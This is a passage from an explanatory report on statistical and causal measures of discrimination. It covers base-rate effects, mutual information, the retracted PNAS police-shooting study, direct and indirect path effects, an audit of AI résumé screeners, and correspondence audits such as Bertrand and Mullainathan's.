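which grows in size as the group shrinks. In a town with few believers the overall rate is almost the non-believers' rate, so comparing believers with everyone is nearly the same as comparing them with non-believers. Where believers are half of the applicants, their own low rate pulls down the average to which the measure compares them. An auditor who compares each group with the company average is using Suppes's measure, perhaps without knowing it. Of two firms with the same rule, the one with fewer believers among its applicants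 will seem to treat them worse. Dividing by the overall rate instead of subtracting it has the same fault, with values of 0.75, 0.63 and 0.60 in the three towns.

The choice between Suppes and Eells does not affect whether an attribute is found to raise or lower the chance of a favourable decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out that a cause raises the probability of its effect by one of these comparisons exactly when it does by the other. The factor 1 − p is positive whenever there are any non-believers, so it can change the size of the result but not the sign.

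### Mutual information

Mutual information comes from the theory of communication. It measures how far an observer's uncertainty about a decision falls when they learn the applicant's religion. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability r is

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r),

which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. In the first town the overall hiring rate is 0.40, so an observer who knows nothing about an applicant faces an uncertainty of H(0.40) = 0.971 bits. For an observer who knows the applicant's religion, it is H(0.30) = 0.881 if the applicant is a believer and H(0.50) = 1 if not, or 0.941 on average. The difference of 0.030 bits is the mutual information. In the third town, 99 applicants in 100 are non-believers. Learning an applicant's religion there usually confirms what the observer would have guessed, and the figure drops to 0.0012.

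*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists mutual information among the measures of how large discrimination is, alongside differences and ratios of selection rates. Some researchers also use it to train fairer classifiers. In *InfoFair*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) train a model to minimize its prediction error plus a multiple of the mutual information between its predictions and people's protected attributes. They note that mutual information is zero exactly when the predictions are statistically independent of the attribute, which for yes-or-no decisions means equal selection rates. So mutual information and the plain difference are zero in the same cases, and differ only in how they measure the size of a disparity.

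This disagreement matters little for training. A training run uses one population, and Kang and colleagues treat the uncertainty about the attribute as a constant because people's demographics do not change during training. The penalty for a 20-point gap is about 26 times smaller in the third town than in the first. But prediction error is also an average over people, so changing the decisions for 1% of them reduces accuracy about 50 times less than changing the decisions for half of them. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone compares scores between populations and mistakes the 26-fold difference for a difference in how fairly two models behave.

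### A test of six fairness measures

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, tested whether six fairness measures are immune to changes in the "group ratio", their name for the base rate. Each measure takes a rate within the protected group and subtracts the same rate within the other group:

- Statistical parity: the selection rate, which makes this measure the observed disparity.
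- Accuracy equality: the share of correct decisions.
- Equal opportunity: the selection rate among people who in fact belong to the positive class, such as borrowers who would repay.
- Predictive equality: the selection rate among people who do not belong to it.
- Positive predictive parity: the share of favourable decisions that are correct.
- Negative predictive parity: the share of unfavourable decisions that are correct.

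Only equal opportunity and predictive equality passed. Statistical parity failed, which seems to contradict the table above, where it stays at −0.20.

The two results are compatible because Brzezinski and colleagues let the selection rates vary. They generated every possible set of counts for 56 people divided by group, true class and decision, which gave 553,270,671 combinations. They treated all combinations as equally likely and asked whether the distribution of a measure's values changes with the group ratio, which they varied from 1/28 to 27/28. At the lowest ratio, the protected group has two members, so its selection rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

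Counting the combinations shows why two of the measures passed. If a group has k members who would repay, the number of them who get a loan takes each value from 0 to k in equally many combinations, so their selection rate has a roughly flat distribution for any k. The group's overall selection rate comes from adding two such counts, one for the members who would repay and one for the others. Such sums fall in the middle more often than at the extremes, just as two dice come up 7 more often than 12, and how much more often depends on the group's size and make-up.

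So the test is about which values to expect from a measure when nothing is known about the decisions, which may help someone choose a measure for a small dataset. An auditor who wants to know whether the same treatment gets the same score in a larger group needs a different test. All six measures pass that test because each compares rates within groups, so adding people to one group changes none of the measures if the proportions inside each group stay the same.

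Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six kinds of classifier to predict from US census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew samples of 1,100 people in which the share of women ranged from 1% to 99%, and the six measures behaved much alike as that share changed. This agrees with the arithmetic, though the extreme samples contain very few women or very few men. A sample with 1% women has 11 women, and only about four of them end up in the third of the data set aside for testing, so we can learn little from a single run even if the average over 50 runs is steady.

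The base rate does affect how precisely an auditor can estimate a difference in rates. With 1,000 applicants, the gap of −0.20 in the table has a standard error of about 0.03 if half are believers and about 0.15 if only ten are. The firm treats believers the same way in both cases, but the auditor could easily miss the gap in the second.

### A group's share of the victims is not its risk

The last row of the table is easy to misread. Where believers are a tenth of the applicants, they make up only 13% of the people whom the firm rejects. Someone might conclude that rejection is mostly a problem for non-believers, yet the firm rejects 70% of believers and 50% of non-believers. Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of figure. If R stands for rejection, then

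P(A=1 | R) / P(A=0 | R) = [P(R | A=1) / P(R | A=0)] × p / (1 − p).

The left side is the ratio of the groups' shares of the rejected, and the bracket is the ratio of their risks of rejection. In this town the risk ratio is 1.4 and the base-rate factor is 1/9, so the left side is about 0.16, which means that about 13% of the rejected are believers and 87% are non-believers.

A well-known study of fatal shootings by US police in 2015 went wrong on this point. David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and colleagues published it in the journal PNAS in 2019, using newly collected data on the officers involved. Their statistical model predicted the victim's race from the officers' race and the county's population make-up and crime rates. They reported that the victim in a typical shooting was 6.67 times less likely to be Black than white. They took this as a sign that any disparity ran against white people,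 and also concluded that white officers were no more likely than others to shoot members of minorities.

Knox and Mummolo (2019), in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, objected that the data included only shootings, so they could not be used to estimate how often an encounter with the police ends in one. They imagined police meeting 100 civilians in identical circumstances, 10 Black and 90 white, and shooting five of the Black civilians and nine of the white ones. The risk of being shot is 50% for Black civilians and 10% for white civilians. But because nine of the 14 victims (64%) are white, the PNAS article's method would find no bias against Black people. In the formula above, the ratio of Black to white victims is 5/9, which is the risk ratio of 5 multiplied by the encounter ratio of 10/90. To rule out bias, a researcher would have to show that Black people's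 share of the victims is no larger than their share of the encounters.

The claim about officers has the same flaw. Suppose Black officers meet 90 Black and 10 white civilians, white officers meet 10 Black and 90 white civilians, and each group of officers shoots five Black and nine white civilians. The two groups' shooting records look identical, but the white officers shot half of the Black civilians they met, while the Black officers shot about 6%. In their January 2020 letter in PNAS, Knox and Mummolo added that controlling for further variables, such as the number of crimes each racial group commits, does not solve the problem.

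The authors first corrected the article and then asked the journal to retract it. In *Statement on the retraction of "Officer characteristics and racial disparities"*, Cesario and Johnson (2020) maintained that their data and method were valid for studying the race of people killed by police. They wrote that they had been wrong to draw conclusions about everyone who interacts with the police, and accepted that their work could not show whether Black and white Americans face the same risk. They gave continued misuse of the article as a reason for the retraction. They later amended the statement and, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020), denied that they had acted because of public pressure or because they disliked the politics of people who cited them.

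Even with the right formula, researchers disagree about which population p should describe. According to Cesario and Johnson's summary of earlier research, police kill more Black Americans than expected from their share of the population, but not more than expected from estimates of their share of violent crime, at least in the 90 to 95% of cases in which the person posed an immediate threat. Knox and Mummolo regard the share of encounters as the relevant figure and agree that it is very hard to estimate. They criticise the PNAS article for claiming to avoid choosing a population when its method in effect assumed that police meet equal numbers of Black and white civilians. The choice of population also determines which differences in treatment the comparison can detect. If race affects whom the police stop, a comparison limited to encounters leaves that effect out. Even a correct comparison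 of risks would be an observed disparity, which equals Δ only if race and the shootings have no common cause.

### Is a rare cause a weak one?

Reading a share as a risk is a mistake, but using mutual information or Suppes's measure is not. Some researchers also give principled reasons for letting a measure depend on the base rate.

Sprenger argues against dependence on the base rate. He first considers how a cause's strengths for different effects should combine, using extra homework as an example. If homework makes a pass without honours more likely, its strength as a cause of passing at all should be greater than its strength as a cause of passing with honours. If it makes a pass without honours less likely, its strength as a cause of passing at all should be smaller. He proves that a measure with this property must be the probability of the effect given the cause minus its probability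 given some alternative. The theorem doesn't determine the alternative. Using the whole population gives Suppes's measure, and using the absence of the cause gives Eells's.

To decide between them, Sprenger considers a drug trial with 100 patients in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. Two thirds of the patients take the drug, so Suppes's measure equals (1 − 2/3)Δ and must lie between −1/3 and 1/3. If the group sizes were reversed, the limits would be −2/3 and 2/3. Both trials test the same drug and should allow the same conclusions about its strength, so Sprenger rejects Suppes's measure.

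This argument applies directly to correspondence audits, experiments in which an auditor sends out applications that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute, such as a name. The auditor chooses how many applications carry each kind of name, and that choice should not affect the verdict on the employer. The argument applies less directly to a town, because no researcher decided that a tenth of the people there would be believers. Someone could reply that the number of believers is a real feature of the town and bears on how much religion matters there. To extend Sprenger's conclusion to the town, we have to assume that discrimination is a feature of how the firm decides. That assumption is plausible for most audits, and the number of believers in town is not part of how the firm decides.

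Sprenger's second theorem gives less support on this point than it may seem to. It concerns chains in which one variable affects another only through a third, as sex affects admission only through department in the Berkeley model. The overall effect is the product of the effects along the two links, and Sprenger proves that the difference is essentially the only measure that multiplies in this way. But the theorem covers only measures that are functions of the two probabilities P(D=1 | do(A=1)) and P(D=1 | do(A=0)), none of which depends on the base rate. Correlation, which does depend on the base rate, also multiplies along such a chain when every variable has two values.

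Sprenger objects to ratios because they stay the same when an unrelated condition is added to the outcome, not because of base rates. Suppose the firm in the table adds a lottery that eliminates half of the applicants it would have hired. The hiring rates fall to 15% and 25%, which halves the difference to −0.10 but leaves the ratio at 0.6. Likewise, a painkiller that does nothing for cholesterol is, by the ratio, as strong a cause of "less headache and lower cholesterol" as of "less headache". An auditor might prefer the ratio because it stays the same, since the lottery treats everyone alike and the firm is no less biased than before.

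Janzing and colleagues come close to the opposite view of base rates. They postulate that if A influences D and nothing else connects the two, the strength of the influence equals the mutual information between them. All of the statistical dependence between A and D then comes from A's influence, so they consider the amount of dependence a natural measure of its strength. By this measure, religion influences hiring about 26 times as strongly in the first town as in the third. Under a second postulate, the strength may depend on how common each value of the cause is, but not on the process that made it so. They also reject Δ as a measure of strength, because it can be zero when effects on different people cancel out.

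Janzing and colleagues don't insist that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and they discuss channel capacity as an alternative. Capacity is the largest mutual information that a mechanism could produce under any base rate. For the firm in the table, it is 0.030 bits in all three towns, and the mutual information would reach that value if about 51% of applicants were believers. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as the factual influence of a cause and capacity as its potential influence. They prefer to measure factual influence because capacity can depend on values of the cause that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data.

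That is a reason to avoid capacity when the data are sparse, but it has little to do with what strength is. It also does not apply to a correspondence audit, where the auditor can create as many applications from believers as the study needs.

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, favor measuring potential influence. They imagine a city with very few smokers in which smoking always leads to lung cancer. Smoking there has a small factual influence on cancer but a very high potential influence. Their practical interest is in genes, where a state that is rare in one dataset may be common under other biological conditions. A researcher therefore wants a measure of the gene's effect that still holds under those conditions. An auditor has a similar interest in a firm that plans to expand from the third town to the first, because its rule would then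 apply to fifty times as many believers.

Gao and colleagues list properties that a measure of potential influence should have and prove that capacity has all of them. For example, it should be zero only if the cause makes no difference, and it should not increase when noise further distorts the effect. They compare capacity with a simpler measure, the mutual information that would result if every value of the cause were equally common. The simpler measure can change when a category is split, even if the new groups are treated alike, which is a problem for attributes such as race or religion, where someone has to choose the categories. If a researcher splits the non-believers into atheists and agnostics, whom the firm treats alike, and gives all three groups equal weight, the simpler measure falls from 0.030 to 0.027 bits, while capacity stays the same.

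Capacity and mutual information are not well suited to an audit, however. They are never negative, so they do not show which group the firm favours, and few people could say whether 0.03 bits is a lot. For a yes-or-no attribute without a common cause, Δ also describes potential influence, but its sign shows which group is favoured and it is measured in percentage points.

### Severity and total harm

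Gao and colleagues allow that either kind of influence may be preferable, depending on the setting. Discrimination has settings of both kinds.

A rejected applicant wants to know how much their religion counted against them, and the answer is the same whether they are one of ten believers or one of five hundred. A measure that increases with the size of the group would be dangerous here because it would give the smallest minorities the least protection. If a firm hires half of all non-believers but no believers, in a town where 1% of applicants are believers, then believers lose five jobs per 1,000 applicants. If another firm lowers believers' chances by two percentage points in a town where they are half of the applicants, they lose ten jobs per 1,000 applicants. A ranking by total harm puts the second firm first, although the first firm reduces each believer's chance of being hired by 25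 times as much.

An agency with few inspectors has a different problem. If two firms have equally many applicants and Δ is −0.20 at both, but believers are half of the applicants at one and a hundredth at the other, correcting the first firm restores 100 jobs per 1,000 applicants and correcting the second restores two. To ignore the base rate here would be to ignore 98 people. (Some legal tests take group size into account as well.)

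Even someone who cares about total harm has no reason to use correlation or mutual information, because neither measures it. In a fourth town, where 90% of applicants are believers, the firm from the table would deny them 180 jobs per 1,000 applicants, nine times as many as in the town with 10%. Yet the covariance is −0.018 in both towns, and the mutual information is about 0.011 bits in both. These measures reflect how much of the variation in decisions comes from variation in religion, and religion varies little in a town with few believers or few non-believers. They are therefore largest when the groups are roughly equal in size. If the disadvantaged group is the majority, as it may well be, a factual measure of influence shrinks as the number of people harmed grows.

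The direct measure of total harm is the number of favourable decisions that a group loses, which is the number of applicants times the group's share of them times the average loss per member. This product assumes that hiring one more believer would not cost anyone else a job. The average loss per member is the size of Δ if there is no common cause. If there is one, the average loss is the size of the group-specific effect, since the people who lose jobs for being believers are the actual believers. In the original town of the previous section, the effect among believers was −0.26, so the 500 believers among the 1,000 applicants lost 130 jobs. Using Δ would have given 100. When the number of believers halved, the loss fell to 65 jobs, whether the other believers had given up their faith or moved away.

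If an auditor publishes both the effect among members of the group and the base rate, readers can calculate the total. They can't recover either number from the total alone, because a loss of ten jobs per 1,000 applicants could mean a small penalty for many people or a large one for a few.

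## Which part of the effect counts as discrimination?

The interventional effect Δ adds up all the ways an attribute affects a decision, so harms and favours can cancel, and a firm that discriminates can have a Δ of zero. But a nonzero Δ may come from qualifications that the employer has good reason to want. Researchers therefore divide Δ into the effects along separate causal paths. These effects are independent of the base rate under the same conditions as Δ. Researchers still disagree about which paths are legitimate, and the answer can determine whether a firm counts as discriminating.

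Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, argues that only the direct path matters in hiring disputes. He quotes a US appeals court that asked in 1996 whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". On this view, a court does not ask how sex or race affects people's qualifications, or how qualifications affect hiring.

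### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a firm values voluntary work in applicants, and believers have done more of it because their congregations organise it. The firm also marks applicants down for being believers. Nothing else connects religion, voluntary work and hiring.

| | Believers (A=1) | Non-believers (A=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with voluntary experience | 75% | 25% |
| Hiring rate with experience | 50% | 60% |
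| Hiring rate without experience | 30% | 40% |
| Overall hiring rate | 45% | 45% |

Δ and the observed disparity are both zero here, but a believer has a 10-point lower chance than a non-believer with the same experience.

To separate the two influences, let M₁ and M₀ be the experience that an applicant would have under do(A=1) and do(A=0). Let D(1, M₀) be the decision if the firm treated the applicant as a believer but the applicant had the experience of their non-believing self. Pearl's definitions are then

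natural direct effect = P(D(1, M₀)=1) − P(D(0, M₀)=1),

natural indirect effect = P(D(0, M₁)=1) − P(D(0, M₀)=1).

The direct effect changes how the firm sees the applicant's religion and keeps the experience. The indirect effect does the reverse. If there are no common causes, as here, an auditor can calculate both from ordinary rates:

natural direct effect = Σ_m [P(D=1 | A=1, m) − P(D=1 | A=0, m)] P(m | A=0),

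natural indirect effect = Σ_m P(D=1 | A=0, m) [P(m | A=1) − P(m | A=0)].

With the numbers in the table, the direct effect is 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.60) + 0.75 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.10. The indirect effect is 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.25) + 0.40 × (0.25 − 0.75) = +0.10, which cancels the direct effect.

Pearl explains the direct and indirect effects as answers to different policy questions. At this firm, the direct effect is how much non-believers' hiring would change if the firm treated their applications as though believers had sent them. The indirect effect is how much it would change if non-believers gained as much voluntary experience as believers have. Such effects can also cancel outside hiring, as in Pearl's example of a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy causes clots too, so the pill could raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancies.

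### When the parts do not add up

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to Δ because voluntary experience raises the hiring rate by 20 percentage points for both believers and non-believers. Suppose instead that the firm rewards experience only in non-believers and hires 45% of believers whether they have it or not. Δ is still zero and the indirect effect is still +0.10, but the direct effect is now 0.25 × (−0.15) + 0.75 × (+0.05) = 0, so the two effects no longer add up to Δ.

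Pearl proves that the general relation involves a change in the opposite direction:

Δ = direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 − indirect effect of changing A from 1 to 0.

This firm ignores believers' experience, so giving them the experience of non-believers would change nothing. The last term is therefore zero and the equation holds. In their study of AI résumé screeners, Yu and colleagues avoid the complication by defining the indirect effect as P(D(1, M₁)=1) − P(D(1, M₀)=1), so that it and the direct effect always add up to Δ. By their definition, this firm's indirect effect is 0 rather than +0.10. Two auditors may therefore report different indirect effects for the same firm without either having made a mistake.

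The direct effect also depends on which group's experience the auditor holds fixed. It is zero with the experience of non-believers, but 0.75 × (−0.15) + 0.25 × (+0.05) = −0.10 with that of believers. The firm treats experienced believers worse than experienced non-believers, but inexperienced believers slightly better than inexperienced non-believers. The direct effect, like Δ, can therefore be zero even when the attribute has opposite effects on different people.

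### When opposite effects fall on different people

In the extreme case, changing the attribute would flip every person's result, although Δ is zero. This happens under the "exclusive or" rule from the first section, D = A XOR Z, where D is 1 if exactly one of A and Z is 1. Suppose a coin toss sends each of a firm's job applications to one of two managers. If Z is 0, the application goes to a manager who hires every believer and no non-believers, and if Z is 1, it goes to a manager who does the opposite. The hiring rate is then 50% under both do(A=1) and do(A=0).

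There is no mediator, so the whole effect is direct, and separating direct from indirect effects does not help. It does help to separate the applications by manager, because Δ is +1 for one manager and −1 for the other. Across both managers, Δ = P(Z=0) − P(Z=1), where Z=0 is the manager who favours believers. If that manager reads 70% of the applications, Δ is +0.40, whatever share of the applicants are believers.

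Auditors can look for such cases by calculating effects for narrower groups. In the start-up from the first section, a 20-point penalty for younger women and a 20-point advantage for older women averaged out to zero. But Plečko and Bareinboim show that actual women lose an average of three to four points because of their sex. Women in their model are more often young, so the penalty outweighs the advantage. Comparing only younger applicants shows the full 20-point penalty.

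A defendant can also use narrower groups to its advantage. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company takes 10 points off the chances of every woman with less than 20 years of education, which lowers women's chances by about 9 points on average. The company says it cares mainly about highly educated applicants, among whom it treats women and men alike. This is true, but it's no defence against a complaint from the many women with less education.

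### Holding the legitimate reasons fixed

Instead of averaging over a mediator, an auditor can set it to the same value for everyone. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, base their criterion on this idea. For a set of variables K, they require that

P(D=1 | do(A=1), do(K=k)) = P(D=1 | do(A=0), do(K=k))

for every possible value k. They reserve the name "interventional fairness" for decisions that meet this requirement with every choice of K. This is very strict. The Berkeley model fails it, because sex affects admission through the choice of department. Their more practical version, "justifiable fairness", first divides the other variables into admissible ones, through which the attribute may influence the decision, and inadmissible ones. The equation must then hold for every K that contains all the admissible variables. Both versions often go by the name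 of interventional fairness. If department is admissible, the Berkeley model passes the practical version, although its Δ is −0.14.

Salimi and colleagues illustrate the criterion with two invented colleges. Each has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and department is the only admissible variable.

| | Department A | Department B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| College I, men | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32% |
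| College I, women | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32% |
| College II, men | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 90 (44%) | 50% |
| College II, women | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |

Δ is zero at both colleges. College I admits people according to their hobbies, which match their sex exactly. If everyone applied to Department A, it would admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the college fails.

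College II passes, even though it looks biased against women in both departments. Half of the applicants of each sex are qualified, and both departments admit exactly those who are. The rates differ because 40 of the 50 qualified women apply to Department A, while 40 of the 50 qualified men apply to Department B. If everyone applied to Department A, it would admit half of each sex. Setting a variable therefore differs from comparing people who already share its value, because the people who choose a department may differ in other ways.

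The admission figures alone could not establish this, however, because a college whose departments preferred men could produce the same table. An auditor needs either a record of qualifications or a good reason to assume that they are equally common in both sexes.

Holding admissible variables fixed also exposes some of the cancellation between people. The two managers above fail the test once the application's reader is held fixed, but the auditor has to know which manager read each application. Salimi and colleagues give an example in which an unrecorded trait replaces the manager, and they accept that the decision passes their test although it is unfair to every individual. They prove that a decision is justifiably fair if every causal path from the attribute to the decision goes through an admissible variable. The converse holds only under an assumption called faithfulness, which rules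 out such exact cancellations.

### Following particular paths

Pearl's path-specific effects show how much of Δ each path carries, which fixing variables does not. The analyst selects some of the arrows in the causal graph. Variables respond along these arrows as if A had changed from 0 to 1, and along all others as if A had stayed at 0. The resulting change in the rate of favourable decisions is the effect of the selected paths. Selecting only the direct arrow gives the natural direct effect, and selecting every arrow gives Δ.

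A test of the direct effect alone misses discrimination by proxy. If a firm never asks about religion but rejects people who live near a place of worship, religion has no direct effect on its decisions, and the firm passes. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) therefore adds a measure of indirect discrimination, the effect along all paths through "redlining attributes" such as a person's address. Makhlouf and colleagues divide the paths in the same way in a hiring example. They allow sex to affect hiring through education but not through hobbies, which tend to reveal an applicant's sex.

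Let B stand for the qualifications and R for the proxies. If neither affects the other and the analyst has recorded every common cause, the effect through the proxies is

Σ P(D=1 | A=0, b, r, z) P(b | A=0, z) [P(r | A=1, z) − P(r | A=0, z)] P(z),

where the sum runs over all values of b, r and z. Only the proxies change from the values typical of one group to those typical of the other.

The calculation is harder if proxies affect qualifications, as when a person's address determines their school. To isolate the path from religion through address and schooling to hiring, we must change the address that determines the school but keep the address the firm considers the same. Pearl shows that such an effect can be impossible to calculate from data even when every common cause is recorded. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, consider path-specific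 criteria often impractical for this reason and prefer conditions that use only interventions. However, an employer cannot learn from a pass or fail result how much of a gap comes from proxies.

### Do the parts ignore the base rate?

With a common cause Z in the model, the natural direct effect becomes

Σ_{z,m} [P(D=1 | A=1, m, z) − P(D=1 | A=0, m, z)] P(m | A=0, z) P(z).

Like the formula for Δ, this formula does not contain the factor P(a | z). The term P(m | A=0, z) is the share of non-believers who have voluntary experience, not the share of people who are non-believers. P(a | z) is also absent from the natural indirect effect and from the formula for proxies above. A loss of faith therefore leaves all of these effects unchanged, while migration can change them, as with Δ.

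Salimi and colleagues' criterion also doesn't depend on how common each value of K is in either group, because setting K removes the mechanism for K as well as the one for A. In the hiring example, fixing voluntary experience at either level gives a gap of −0.10, whether or not believers do more voluntary work.

Effects that condition on A=a are different, like the effect among believers in the second section. Plečko and Bareinboim's direct effect among women, for example, has the weights

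P(z | A=1) = P(A=1 | z) P(z) / p,

which contain the factor that the intervention removed. Suppose that half of the start-up's applicants are young, and that women are 60% of the young applicants and 40% of the older ones. The direct effect among women is then 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × (+0.20) = −0.04. If women's shares fall to 30% and 10%, three quarters of the remaining women are young and the effect among them is −0.10. The average over all applicants is zero in both cases.

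### What happened with eight résumé screeners

The PopResume study by Yu and colleagues is the largest application of these ideas to AI hiring tools that this report describes. Earlier studies often inserted a name or a statement of the applicant's sex into a résumé. This measures the effect of the inserted signal, but it breaks the link between sex and the rest of the résumé, so it can't show how much of a gap comes through education or experience.

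To keep that link, the researchers sampled workers aged 18 to 44 in five occupations from the 2023 American Community Survey, which records each person's sex, race, age, state and education. They predicted years of work experience with a model trained on a long-running survey of US households. They chose first names by sex and age from Social Security records, and surnames by race from census figures. They then used fixed rules to turn each of the 60,884 profiles into a résumé. The screeners scored each résumé from 0 to 100, as plain text or as an image with or without an artificial portrait photo.

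Yu and colleagues counted education and experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. They counted paths that pass through a proxy and then a qualification towards the proxies. The size of each part can depend on which one the analyst changes first, so they averaged over the two orders. They tested four language models and four models that read images, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in both sets. The seven models include small or older ones such as Mistral-7B and GPT-4o.

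With five occupations, three formats, two attributes (sex and race) and four models per format, there were 120 cases. Yu and colleagues describe five patterns, which can overlap:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé states neither sex nor race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
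| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The 49 direct effects probably arise because the researchers grouped first names into male, female and neutral ones, and simplified surnames, states and education in a similar way. Whatever a particular name signals beyond its category then counts as direct. Without a photo, the true direct effect should be zero, because the rules for writing the résumés use sex and race only through the listed qualifications and proxies. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that the models infer an applicant's sex or race from names and other details and then use it, but an effect that reaches the model through a name goes through a proxy and so isn't direct.

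This affects the cancellations too. When Mistral-7B scored construction labourers, the direct effect favoured women by 2.43 points and the proxies favoured men by 2.43. These two effects are probably parts of the same signal, and they sum to almost zero. GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers are a more convincing example of cancellation. Qualifications favoured men by 1.63 points, while the direct effect and the proxies together favoured women by 1.66, so the total was about zero. Only two of the six cancellations have a statistically significant effect through qualifications. In the other four, there is little evidence that legitimate and illegitimate influences opposed each other.

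An effect is "direct" if it does not pass through any mediator on the analyst's list. Yu and colleagues did not list photos as a mediator, so any effect that passes through them counts as direct. For construction jobs, InternVL2-8B favoured men by 0.14 points without photos and by 7.4 points with them. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of the 20 pairs they compared.

Most of the effects are a few points or less on a 100-point scale. Whether such a difference keeps anyone from getting an interview depends on how the employer uses the scores, and the study did not model that use.

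The formulas in the study weight people by P(z), where Z is race and age when sex is the attribute. They never use the share of women at a given race and age, so we can compare construction labourers, who are mostly men, with nurses, a far higher share of whom are women, without the base rate distorting the comparison. But the mix of ages and races still matters, as the mix of schooling did in the two towns. A screener that penalised only older women would seem harsher in an occupation with more older applicants.

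In construction, most of the people in the average are men, so the result mainly describes how a screener would treat these men if they were women. The effect among women measures the harm to the women who actually apply.

### Who decides which paths are legitimate?

The formulas don't determine whether a mediator is a qualification or a proxy. In the hiring example, if voluntary work is a legitimate qualification, the firm discriminates by 10 points. If it's only a proxy for religion, and the auditor therefore counts every path, the harm and the advantage cancel and the total is zero.

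The researchers mostly leave this choice to others. Salimi and colleagues say that users of their method must make it, and that it expresses social norms. Yu and colleagues call it a normative question whose answer may vary between countries and industries, but they also describe effects through names and addresses as legally impermissible in the United States. (An employer there may defend a gap by showing "business necessity".) *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible.

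Letting an institution choose which mediators are legitimate is a weakness when that institution is under audit, because an employer who may declare any mediator legitimate can excuse everything except the direct effect. Some outside standard has to limit the choice, such as evidence that a qualification improves job performance. Educational testing offers a model. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* discusses a framework in which a pupil's group may affect an answer through the ability the test is supposed to measure, but not directly. This works only if the test's purpose justifies the permitted path, so a question about sailing may be fair in a sailing exam but unfair in a reading test.

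Even a useful qualification may reflect past injustice. A work history, for example, may look like evidence of skill but also reflect earlier employers' discrimination or unequal caring responsibilities at home. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, point out that education can be a legitimate mediator in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. They argue that analysts should not settle such questions alone, and that domain experts, lawyers and the people affected may need a say.

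Zanna and colleagues separate this disagreement about values from uncertainty about which paths exist. They applied three standard methods for inferring a causal graph to the same US income data. One found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. Another found a direct path from sex but none at all from race. The third could establish a complete path only from marital status. Better data might settle which graph is right, but data can't settle whether an employer should be held responsible for a schooling gap it did not create.

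Their remedy is a "Causal Card", a document that records the assumptions behind a fairness claim, the mechanisms it leaves out and how much the result depends on them. For path-specific effects, the most useful entry would be a separate estimate for each mediator and the total under each plausible way of sorting them. A reader who rejects the auditor's view of voluntary work could then see that the total changes from −0.10 to 0.

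## How do experiments measure the effect?

An experiment avoids many of these disputes because the auditor writes the applications and randomly chooses which ones carry a sign of the protected attribute. The applicants are fictitious, so the auditor doesn't need to know how race or religion shaped their lives. But the experiment measures a narrower effect than Δ, because it only shows how an employer's decision changes when the same application carries a different name.

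Researchers call this a correspondence audit. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They worked in four steps.

1. They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés by quality. To disguise the original owners, they used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and the reverse, with local schools and employers.
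2. They searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were far more common in one racial group, and asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are mostly Black names in the records but did not strike many people that way.
3. For most advertisements they picked four suitable résumés, two of higher and two of lower quality. A random draw decided which résumé of each quality got a Black-sounding name. The other two got White-sounding names.
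4. They added a random address and the number of a voicemail box, faxed the résumés, and counted the employers who phoned or e-mailed to arrange an interview.

In total they sent 4,870 résumés, half with each kind of name.

### What the difference in callback rates measures

Let N be the name, with N=1 for a Black-sounding one, and let X be everything else in the application. Among real applicants, N and X are correlated, because parents who choose different names also tend to live in different places and send their children to different schools. In the audit, a random draw replaces the mechanism that normally gives people their names. This is the operation that do(N=a) describes, carried out in practice. Nothing that influences the employer also influences the draw, so the name and the callback have no common cause. As in Pearl's derivation in the second section, observing and setting then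 give the same result:

P(D=1 | N=a) = P(D=1 | do(N=a)).

The plain difference in callback rates is therefore an interventional effect, and the auditor doesn't have to adjust it for anything. The draw also produced similar groups of résumés, as intended. In both groups, 72% listed a college degree and the average work experience was about 7.8 years.

However, this is the effect of a name that suggests a race, and not the total effect of belonging to that race. (Whether perceived race is something one can sensibly set is a separate question.) The auditor holds fixed whatever race might influence, such as schooling, address and work history. If P*(x) is the share of applications with content x that the auditor sends, the audit measures

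Σ_x [P(D=1 | do(N=1), X=x) − P(D=1 | do(N=0), X=x)] P*(x).

The gap an audit measures can differ greatly from Δ. Δ was zero for the firm in the previous section that valued voluntary work, but an auditor who sent it otherwise identical applications from believers and non-believers would find a gap of −0.10. A firm that discriminates only through applicants' addresses would pass such an audit.

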